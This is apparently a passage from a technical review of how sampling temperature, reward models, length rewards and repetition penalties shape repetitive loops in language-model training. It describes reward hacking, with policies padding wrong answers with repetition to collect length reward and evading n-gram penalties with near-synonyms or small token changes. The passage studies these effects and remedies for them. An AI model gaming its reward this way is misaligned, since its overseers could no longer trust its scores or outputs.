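The best temperature differed between two older studies. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on comparisons labelled by UltraRM-13B, a reward model standing in for human judgment. They sampled the resulting policies at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. UltraRM's scores were highest at 0.7 and considerably lower at the other temperatures, except that one training method did about as well at 1.0.

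The table shows a peak in the middle for a reward model that penalizes loops. The same peak could appear without loops if answers were dull at temperature 0.2 and careless at 1.0. Xiong and colleagues suspected that UltraRM favoured long answers. If so, loops that ran to the 400-token limit might have scored higher for their length and raised the average at 0.2. That average was low, so loops were probably either rare or scored badly.

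Stiennon and colleagues used $T = 0$ for all models in their final human evaluations of summaries because it had worked better than higher temperatures or top-p sampling. Their summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, so there was little room for repetitive loops. That result is not a good guide to current reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens per answer.

The best temperature also depends on the task. Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, added a small network to Llama-3-8B-Instruct that chooses a temperature for each answer or each token. They compared the version that chooses once per answer with six fixed temperatures. For stories and general instructions, the answer that the reward model ArmoRM scored higher won. For mathematics, a correct answer beat an incorrect one, and the two methods split the point if both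 were right or both were wrong. The table shows how often each fixed temperature won.

| Fixed temperature | Short stories | General instructions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.3% | 46.9% | 49.3% |
| 0.2 | 42.8% | 46.7% | 48.9% |
| 0.4 | 43.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| 0.6 | 43.4% | 47.9% | 48.6% |
| 0.8 | 45.5% | 47.2% | 48.6% |
| 1.0 | 47.9% | 45.1% | 48.2% |

ArmoRM rated stories higher when they were sampled at higher temperatures, but this pattern did not hold for general instructions. With 1,000 test prompts per task, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points. The rise for stories is therefore fairly convincing, but the peak at a temperature of 0.4 for general instructions may be due to chance.

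The rise for stories probably came mostly from ordinary text rather than loops, because the prompts asked for only 200 words. Win rates also don't measure how badly an answer lost. A slightly dull story and a story that repeats one sentence each count as one loss, so these figures can't show how ArmoRM scores a loop.

### Choosing temperatures to reduce repetition

In another experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues trained the network specifically to reduce repetition. It could choose a temperature of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 for each token. The language model received 50 tokens of Wikipedia text and wrote ten continuations. The one with the fewest repeated trigrams became the preferred example, and the one with the most became the rejected example. If $\tau^c$ and $\tau^r$ are the sequences of temperatures behind the preferred and rejected texts, training minimises

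$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log P(\tau^c) - \beta \log P(\tau^r)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference between the two probabilities. Training makes the temperatures that produced the less repetitive text more likely, and the language model's weights stay fixed.

Repeated trigrams fell from 0.36% with greedy decoding to 0.22%, a drop of 39%, although the paper's text gives 42%. The network set a temperature above zero in about 94% of cases. Both repetition rates are very low, so the drop mostly reflects fewer occasional repeats, and the experiment provides little evidence about endless loops.

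The preferences came from a count of trigrams, not a learned reward model. The result shows that a network can learn to avoid greedy decoding when the training signal penalizes repetition. If a scorer gave the more repetitive text a higher score, the preferred and rejected examples would swap, and the same formula would push the network towards lower temperatures.

The only baseline was greedy decoding, so it is unclear whether the network did better than a fixed temperature of 0.6 would have. Capping the temperature at 0.6 also prevented the network from using temperatures high enough to produce nonsense, which a repeat count alone would not penalize.

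Users sometimes ask for repetition. In another test, the prompt required every sentence of a story to begin with a word starting with "Ab". The network set an average temperature of 0.21 for the first token of each sentence and 0.55 elsewhere. Its stories followed the rule much better than those written at a fixed temperature of 1.0, but ArmoRM scored the fixed-temperature stories higher in 68.5% of comparisons. The researchers had removed the rule from the prompt they gave ArmoRM, so its scores did not measure whether a story followed the rule. The network's stories may have scored lower because of their repeated openings, the awkward words needed to follow the rule, or both.

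### The temperature of the training data

Temperature also affects how much a reward model can learn about loops. The most useful comparisons are between an answer that loops and one that doesn't. If each answer loops independently with probability $q$, the share of such pairs is $2q(1-q)$. This is 42% when 30% of answers loop, but only 0.2% when one answer in a thousand does. In a dataset of 77,000 pairs, the size that Xiong and colleagues used, there would be about 32,000 such pairs at the higher rate and about 150 at the lower.

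Xiong and colleagues sampled both answers at $T = 1$ and filtered out low-quality responses. This is a sensible way to prepare data, but the filter can also remove the repetitive text from which a reward model would learn to penalize repetition.

If both answers to a prompt were sampled from a model at temperature zero, they would be identical, so comparing them would not help. Researchers can instead use a low temperature above zero, or pair a model's answer with one from another source. For many of their comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues paired a model's summary with a human-written one.

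Pairs of samples can be easier to judge when the samples differ more. Stiennon and colleagues agreed only about 65% of the time when they compared two high-temperature summaries from the same trained policy. They agreed about 80% of the time when they compared a high-temperature summary from a model trained without reinforcement learning with a human-written one. Labels for two similar samples are therefore likely to be noisier, though a pair in which one sample obviously loops should be easy to judge at any temperature.

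A scorer's accuracy on one source of text may not carry over to another. ROUGE, a metric based on word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate people. On summaries from models trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance. Changing the temperature also changes the text, so a reward model should be tested at the temperatures it will be used with.

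### How best-of-n turns rare loops into common ones

The average score can hide a problem that appears with best-of-n. If a reward model scores every loop above every other answer, best-of-n returns a loop whenever the pool contains one, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

| Share of samples that loop | One sample | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 94% | over 99.9% |
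| 2% | 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |

If the reward model instead scored every loop below everything else, best-of-64 would return a loop only when all 64 samples looped, which would practically never happen at a 2% loop rate.

The calculation assumes that every prompt is equally likely to produce a loop. Suppose instead that a tenth of the prompts produce loops in 20% of samples and the rest never do, which gives the same overall rate of 2%. Best-of-64 would then return a loop for almost all of the prompts in the first group and none of the others, or about 10% of all prompts instead of 73%. Since looping varies with difficulty, the figures in the table are probably too high for a realistic mix of prompts.

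How often best-of-64 selects a loop also depends on how far above average loops score. Suppose the scores of ordinary answers follow a normal distribution and one answer in a pool of 64 is a loop. The loop would have to score about 2.3 standard deviations above the average to have an even chance of being selected. At one standard deviation above, it would be selected about once in 50,000 pools. A reward model can therefore score loops above average, and so raise the average score at low temperature, even if best-of-64 selects few of them.

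Higher temperatures also produce more varied answers to choose from. Dhuliawala and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt at temperatures from 0 to 1 and found that most winning answers came from high temperatures on every task, even in mathematics, where greedy decoding gave the most accurate single answers. This is probably because a more varied set includes more very good answers, as well as more very bad ones. Their network solved 78.9% of the mathematics problems when trained only on the temperatures of winning answers, and 81.6% when training also used the temperatures of losing answers.

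Some systems mix temperatures to get both reliable and varied answers. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, sampled half of each pool at 0.2 and half at 0.8, then used a reward model to select an answer. They describe low-temperature text as more repetitive, but their example concerns refusals. When a user asked for a chief executive's phone number, the reward model selected an answer with an invented number from pools of 2 or 4 candidates and a refusal from pools of 8, 16 or 32. This is only one prompt, but it shows how a larger pool can add a good answer that a smaller one lacks.

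A larger pool can introduce a loop in the same way, and mixing temperatures only partly prevents this. If 4% of the low-temperature answers looped and none of the others did, a pool of 64 answers, half of them low-temperature, would still have a 73% chance of containing a loop.

Best-of-n can also help to correct a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues sampled summaries at $T = 0.7$, selected the best with an early reward model, and sent some of those to labellers. One later reward model learned from 1,426 comparisons between a best-of-8 summary and a human-written one. If 2% of samples had looped and the early model had scored loops highest, about 210 of those comparisons would have included a loop, rather than about 29 without selection. The labellers could then have marked the loops down.

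### The sampling temperature during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the answers that a policy samples for training are called rollouts, and their temperature affects how quickly the policy can learn about loops. To simplify, suppose training can change only the probability of a loop, written as $q = \sigma(\theta)$, and that the scores of loops and other answers stay fixed. The average score then changes with $\theta$ at the rate

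$$\frac{dM}{d\theta} = q(1-q)(s_L-s_R)$$

If 30% of rollouts loop, this is 0.21 per point of difference between the scores. If 0.1% loop, it is about 0.001, or 210 times weaker, and a batch of 16 rollouts would have a 1.6% chance of containing a loop.

A policy trained with rollouts at $T = 1$ could therefore loop when sampled at $T = 0.2$, even if the reward model would have penalized those loops. Lowering the rollout temperature would let the reward model penalize more loops. But if the reward model scored loops highly, the same change would help the policy learn to produce them.

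Low-temperature rollouts also resemble one another, so comparing them provides less training signal. Some training methods compare each answer's score only with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. If all the scores are the same, the reward provides no training signal.

A rollout temperature of 1 does not guarantee that loops stay rare, since Cheng and colleagues' collapsed run used $T = 1$.

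The training runs described earlier compared different rewards, not different rollout temperatures, so they can't show which of these effects is larger.

### An experiment that would connect temperature to coverage

Low-temperature training data could plausibly improve how a reward model scores loops, but the experiments described here did not test this. None of them varied the temperature of the training data and then measured how the model scored loops at several sampling temperatures.

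A direct test could start with a model that loops often at low temperature and rarely at $T = 1$, such as OpenThinker3-1.5B. Researchers would collect three sets of comparisons for the same prompts, with people choosing the better answer in each pair:

- answers sampled at $T = 1$
- answers sampled at $T = 0.2$
- answers sampled at $T = 0.2$, with every loop replaced by a non-looping answer sampled at the same temperature

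Researchers would train several reward models on each set, using the same number of comparisons and different random seeds. If 10% of answers at $T = 0.2$ looped, independently of one another, about 3,600 of 20,000 pairs would contain exactly one looping answer.

Every reward model would then score the same new answers, sampled at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. People who didn't know the temperatures or scores would label each answer as looping, incoherent or neither. The main result would be the difference in score between looping and non-looping answers to the same prompt, matched as closely as possible for length.

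If reward models learn to penalize loops from seeing them in the training data, those trained on the complete $T = 0.2$ set should penalize loops more than those trained on either of the other sets. If removing the loops from the training data made no difference, the models must have either learned the penalty from something else in the low-temperature answers or not learned it at all.

The last step would be to train separate policies at $T = 0.2$ and $T = 1$ with each kind of reward model, then test every policy at both temperatures. If the reward causes the looping, policies should loop more when their reward model scores loops higher than other answers. If the reward model penalizes loops but policies trained at $T = 1$ are the only ones that still loop at low temperature, the likely cause is that they rarely produced loops during training.

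## Length rewards, repetition penalties and other remedies

A reward can encourage repetition even when no learned model computes it. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models with a reward formula based only on whether the final answer was right and how long the response was. After enough training, the models lengthened their responses to hard questions by repeating themselves instead of learning to solve the questions.

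### A reward that paid for padding

The researchers had started with a simpler reward of one point for a correct answer. Under that reward, responses kept growing until many hit the length limit without finishing, and accuracy fell. They therefore added length to the formula. For a response of $L$ tokens with a limit of $L_{\max}$, the reward is

$$R(L) = r_{\text{end}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{end}})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

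This curve moves smoothly from $r_{\text{start}}$ for a very short response to $r_{\text{end}}$ for one close to the limit. In the main experiments, correct answers went from 2 down to 1, and wrong answers went from −10 up to 0. The idea was to reward concise solutions while giving the model a reason to think for longer when it was likely to fail. A response that reached the limit, which was 14,336 tokens, scored −10. The formula gives these values:

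| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.95 | −9.53 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 12,000 | 1.06 | −0.64 |

Lengthening a response from 2,000 to 12,000 tokens adds 8.9 points if the answer is wrong and subtracts 0.9 if it is right. If the extra tokens don't change the answer, padding raises the average score whenever the chance of being right is below 10/11, or about 91%. At a 50% chance, the average gain is 4.0 points.

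The formula doesn't depend on the content of the extra tokens, and repetition is an easy way to produce them. Yeo and colleagues also found that the reward pushed length up more strongly when training accuracy was low, which is consistent with the calculation and led to more repetition. There was no grading error; rewarding length was enough to encourage repetition, as in the earlier invented example of a reward model that favours long answers.

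### A penalty on each repeated token

To stop the repetition, the researchers added a penalty that works through a response as follows:

1. Start with an empty set of n-grams and a penalty of zero for every token.
2. Read the n-gram that begins at the current token.
3. If that n-gram is already in the set, give each of its tokens a fixed penalty.
4. Add the n-gram to the set, move forward one token and return to step 2, stopping when fewer than n tokens remain.

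They used 40-grams and a penalty of −0.05 per token, so the doubled sentence about the cat would lose nothing, since it has only 14 tokens. With trigrams, it would lose 0.35 points, 0.05 for each of the seven tokens in the second copy and nothing for the first. A token inside several repeated trigrams loses 0.05 only once, because step 3 sets the token's penalty rather than adding to it.

A total like this isn't diluted in a long answer, as a ratio is. In the earlier example, a 2,000-token answer spends its last 200 tokens repeating a ten-token phrase. Its rep-3 is only 0.094, but the algorithm penalizes 190 of its tokens, for a total of 9.5 points.

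Yeo and colleagues found that penalizing the repeated tokens worked better than subtracting one penalty from the reward for the whole response, presumably because the model can then learn from where the repetition happened. If a response contains 5,000 tokens of sound reasoning and then a loop, a single penalty at the end also counts against the reasoning.

### Why the penalty and the answer need different discounts

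PPO, the training algorithm in these experiments, evaluates each token partly by the rewards that come after it. A reward $l$ tokens later counts $\gamma^l$ times as much as an immediate one, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty 100 tokens later keeps 37% of its weight, and one 1,000 tokens later keeps almost none. A penalty for a loop therefore mostly affects the tokens in the loop and those just before it.

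The reward for a correct answer arrives only at the end, but it has to reach useful steps thousands of tokens earlier. Even with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.999$, a token 5,000 places before the end would receive less than 1% of it. The researchers therefore gave the two rewards separate discount factors. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks and two broader ones for Llama-3.1-8B, which had first been trained on long solutions by a stronger model.

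| Discount for correctness | Discount for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
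| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

Discounting the correctness reward clearly did harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, the model ended up worse than it started on all four benchmarks. The evidence that discounting the repetition penalty helps is weaker. With a factor of 0.999, the model scored only 0.3 to 2.3 points higher than with no discount on three benchmarks, and slightly lower on the fourth.

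A strong discount also limits the total penalty for a loop. With a discount factor of 0.99, the token that starts a loop receives a total penalty of at most 0.05/(1 − 0.99), or 5 points, even if the loop never ends. Padding a wrong answer from 2,000 to 12,000 tokens raises its reward by 8.9 points, so starting a loop could still increase the total reward. That may be one reason Yeo and colleagues needed a stronger penalty when accuracy was low.

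The same model was trained twice with the cosine reward, once with the repetition penalty and once without. With the penalty, responses were shorter and benchmark accuracy was higher. Because the rest of the reward was the same, this is good evidence that the model had been using repetition to increase its length reward.

The model's use of the word "alternatively," is less reliable evidence. Without the penalty, the word became less common as training went on, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model was exploring fewer approaches. But when they discounted the correctness reward more heavily, the word became more common while accuracy fell, because the model kept abandoning approaches too early.

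### The cost of a trigram penalty

Huang and colleagues added a repetition penalty to a reward that already favoured short answers. In their method, a correct answer earns extra reward if it is shorter than the model's shortest correct answer to the same problem so far. Their penalty was the share of tokens in repeated trigrams, with a weight of 1. These are the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with the average number of tokens per response in brackets:

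| | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.7% (2,066) | 79.2% (6,449) | 29.4% (14,615) |
| Length reward | 79.1% (661) | 81.1% (2,978) | 26.6% (8,171) |
| Length reward and repetition penalty | 73.6% (404) | 73.1% (2,782) | 17.7% (6,996) |

The penalty lowered accuracy by 5.5, 8.0 and 8.9 percentage points compared with the length reward alone. On MATH500, accuracy fell by 8 points while the number of tokens fell by only 7%.

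The penalty probably upset the balance between rewarding correctness and rewarding concision. Huang and colleagues had designed the length reward to give every correct answer at least 0.3 and no wrong answer more than zero. With up to a full point subtracted for repetition, a long correct answer with more than 30% of its tokens in repeated trigrams could score below a short wrong answer with no repeats. Correct answers may incur the penalty because mathematics often repeats short expressions.

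The lower weight the researchers suggested may help less than it seems. Their training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), rescales rewards by their mean and standard deviation, and they sampled only two responses per problem. If the rescaling happens separately for each problem, as is usual, any two unequal rewards become a positive and a negative value of the same fixed size. If two wrong answers are both short enough to avoid a length penalty, a tiny difference in repeated trigrams would therefore produce as strong an update as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one, whatever the weight.

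Their experiments with the length reward support this concern. Reducing its weight from 1 to 0.5 or 0.1 lowered average accuracy from 62.2% to 59.6% and 59.0%, respectively, instead of bringing it closer to the level reached without the reward. The researchers suspected that the rescaling was the cause.

The two repetition penalties differed in n-gram length, in how they chose which tokens to penalize, in training algorithm and in the reward they were combined with. The cosine reward encouraged padding, so its penalty had harmful repetition to remove. The other reward already discouraged padding, so more of the repetition its penalty removed may have been useful.

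### Thresholds and averages

A repetition penalty can include a threshold so that ordinary repetition isn't penalized. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, using the cosine reward together with a trigram penalty. They split each response into words, calculated the share of repeated trigrams and applied the penalty only if that share exceeded a threshold.

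The threshold is hard to set because a ratio for the whole response can't separate a short loop from acceptable repetition. The villanelle described earlier has a higher rep-3 than the answer that ends in a 200-token loop, so any threshold that allows the poem also allows the loop.

The penalty did not keep training stable either. Around step 526, the model began putting double asterisks around nearly every word and adding meaningless phrases, though it later recovered. By the end of reinforcement learning, accuracy was about two percentage points higher on two medical benchmarks and almost unchanged on two others, but that comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

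Penalizing average repetitiveness creates a different loophole. *SHUSH* examines MMDuet2, an assistant that comments on videos, whose reward includes this kind of penalty. If the assistant has made four replies, each with a repetitiveness of 0.5, a fifth that is just as repetitive leaves the average at 0.5 and does not increase the penalty. A fifth reply at 0.7 raises the average only to 0.54, although it raises the total from 2.0 to 2.7. The reward also penalizes replies that open with the same words, but a rephrased reply can avoid that penalty.

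Ratios within a single answer have much the same weakness. Going from ten copies of a long passage to eleven raises rep-n from about 0.90 to 0.91, so at a weight of 1 the extra copy adds less than 0.01 points to the penalty. The 40-gram penalty adds 5 points, before discounting, for every extra copy of a 100-token passage.

The reward proposed in *SHUSH* charges for each reply. It matches each event in the video with at most one reply. In its simplest form, with $c_i$ for the quality of a matched reply's content and $w_i$ for its timing, the reward is

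$$R = \frac{2\sum_i c_i w_i}{\text{number of replies} + \text{number of events}}$$

For one event, a single perfect reply scores 1. A second reply with the same content lowers the score to 0.67, and a third lowers it to 0.5.

On one benchmark, MMDuet2 made about four replies per event, and 16% of its replies came at the right time. A model trained with a version of the new reward made 1.6 replies per event, with 32% at the right time, but it responded to only 52% of events, compared with 65% for MMDuet2. A more cautious version responded to only 30%. The new models started from a reconstruction of an unreleased MMDuet2 checkpoint, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

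### Changing the language model

Penalties in the reward work only if reinforcement learning can find better text to reinforce. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced, instead changes the way a model learns from existing text. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token $x_t$. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared in the passage, by minimising

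$$-\log p(x_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(c)\big)$$

where $C_t$ contains the earlier tokens other than $x_t$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Before weighting, an earlier token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.1. The model therefore changes most where it is confidently about to repeat something.

In the GPT-2 comparison described earlier, unlikelihood training cut rep-2 from 69% to 24% but also made the model worse at predicting human text, raising perplexity from about 24 to 29. This is a natural side effect, because the penalty also applies to words such as "the" that often need to be repeated.

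Quark, which ranks samples by repetition, instead trains on the model's own output, then generates text using the label for the least repetitive group. It reduced rep-2 to about 40%, with a perplexity of about 26, so it removed less repetition but harmed prediction less. Using both methods reduced rep-2 to about 19%. These figures come from greedy continuations by a small 2019 model, so they may not carry over to long reasoning.

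### Changing the sampler

Changing sampler settings can reduce loops without retraining, and the simplest change is to raise the temperature. According to Ginart and colleagues, open reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 and QwQ generally need a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid loops. However, the earlier experiments showed that raising the temperature can also lead to longer unproductive reasoning and eventually incoherent text.

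Two common alternatives lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A repetition penalty lowers a token's score by the same amount whether it has appeared once or a thousand times. A weak penalty therefore fails to stop an established loop, and a strong one makes it hard for the model to write spaces and full stops. A frequency penalty grows each time a token appears. At a strength of 0.3, a token that has appeared 20 times loses 6 points from its raw score, which cuts its odds by a factor of about 400. In a long response, this eventually suppresses ordinary words and punctuation. At the same strength and temperature zero, QwQ-32B repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then switched to repeating another.

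The LZ penalty depends on repeated passages instead of single tokens. For each possible next token, it calculates how many bits that token would add to a compressed copy of the recent text, and adds a multiple of that number to the token's score. A token that continues a long match adds almost nothing, or even shortens the copy slightly, while a token that has not appeared recently can add 17 bits. Tokens that would continue a repeat therefore become less likely relative to new ones. As a repeated passage moves further back in the text, the penalty weakens and then disappears.

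Ginart and colleagues tested the LZ penalty on two reasoning models with science questions and AIME problems. Loops almost disappeared at every temperature, including zero, and accuracy did not fall. With the ordinary repetition penalty, up to about 4% of responses still looped at low temperature. The LZ penalty slowed generation by 0.55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.03% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

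The penalty's multiplier still has to be chosen carefully: the researchers used 0.15, after finding that 0.1 was sometimes too weak and 0.2 sometimes too strong. At 0.15, the largest possible difference between two tokens is 18 bits, or 2.7 points of raw score, which changes their odds by a factor of about 15. Under greedy decoding, a loop would survive if its next token's raw score were more than 2.7 points above every alternative's. Because each repetition strengthens a loop, the penalty probably works by steering the model away during the first few cycles.

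The method looks back only about 500 tokens, so it can't detect longer cycles. It may also interfere with a legitimate request to write the same letter 100 times.

A sampler penalty does not change what the model has learned or how a reward model scores loops. If researchers use one while generating rollouts, it removes the loops that a good reward model would have penalized, so the policy may still loop without the penalty.

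### Changing the scorer

If a reward model gives repetitive loops high scores, the most direct remedy is to correct it. Researchers can sample answers from the current policy, ask people to compare them and retrain the reward model on the new labels. The training data then includes the policy's latest ways of exploiting the reward model.

Ziegler and colleagues got their best summaries only when they collected labels during training. Doing so made the software more complicated and the labellers' work harder to check. They did not separately measure the effect on repetition. Relabelling also happens after the policy has found an exploit, so the policy can learn a different one before the next round.

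Researchers can add repetitive examples in advance, using a simple program to duplicate sentences or copy the end of an answer many times. Adding 1,000 very repetitive translations with low ratings to BLEURT's training data would raise the share of such examples from 0.02% to 0.4%. Nobody has shown how many are needed to stop a policy from exploiting BLEURT, but the adversarial training by Bukharin and colleagues suggests that about 1,000 well-chosen examples can make a noticeable difference to a reward model.

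If the only repetition in a scorer's training data is exact copying in bad answers, the scorer may accept paraphrased loops and penalize a valid table or a poem with a refrain. The data should include paraphrased loops as bad examples and useful repetition as good ones. Some of the bad examples should be no longer than the good answers they are compared with, or the scorer may learn to penalize length instead of repetition.

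A stronger KL penalty is a poor substitute for these changes, because a loop can already be likely under the reference model.

### Checking a penalty with a second measure

When a penalty depends on a measure of repetition, training pushes the policy to lower that measure by any available means. For example, the 40-gram penalty does not apply if the policy changes one token often enough that no run of 40 tokens recurs. The "check again" loop with numbered steps already does this. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues reported that their policy switched to near-synonyms after they stopped rewarding repetitive answers.

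The check should therefore use a measure that is not part of the reward and fails in a different way. With an exact 40-gram penalty, researchers could count near-repeated blocks after collapsing the digits. If the exact repeats disappear but the near-repeats do not, the policy has probably learned to evade the penalty. Neither count would detect a policy that had switched to incoherent text or stopped giving useful answers, so researchers also need accuracy measurements or human ratings. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the shorter answers would have looked like an improvement if nobody had checked whether they were correct.
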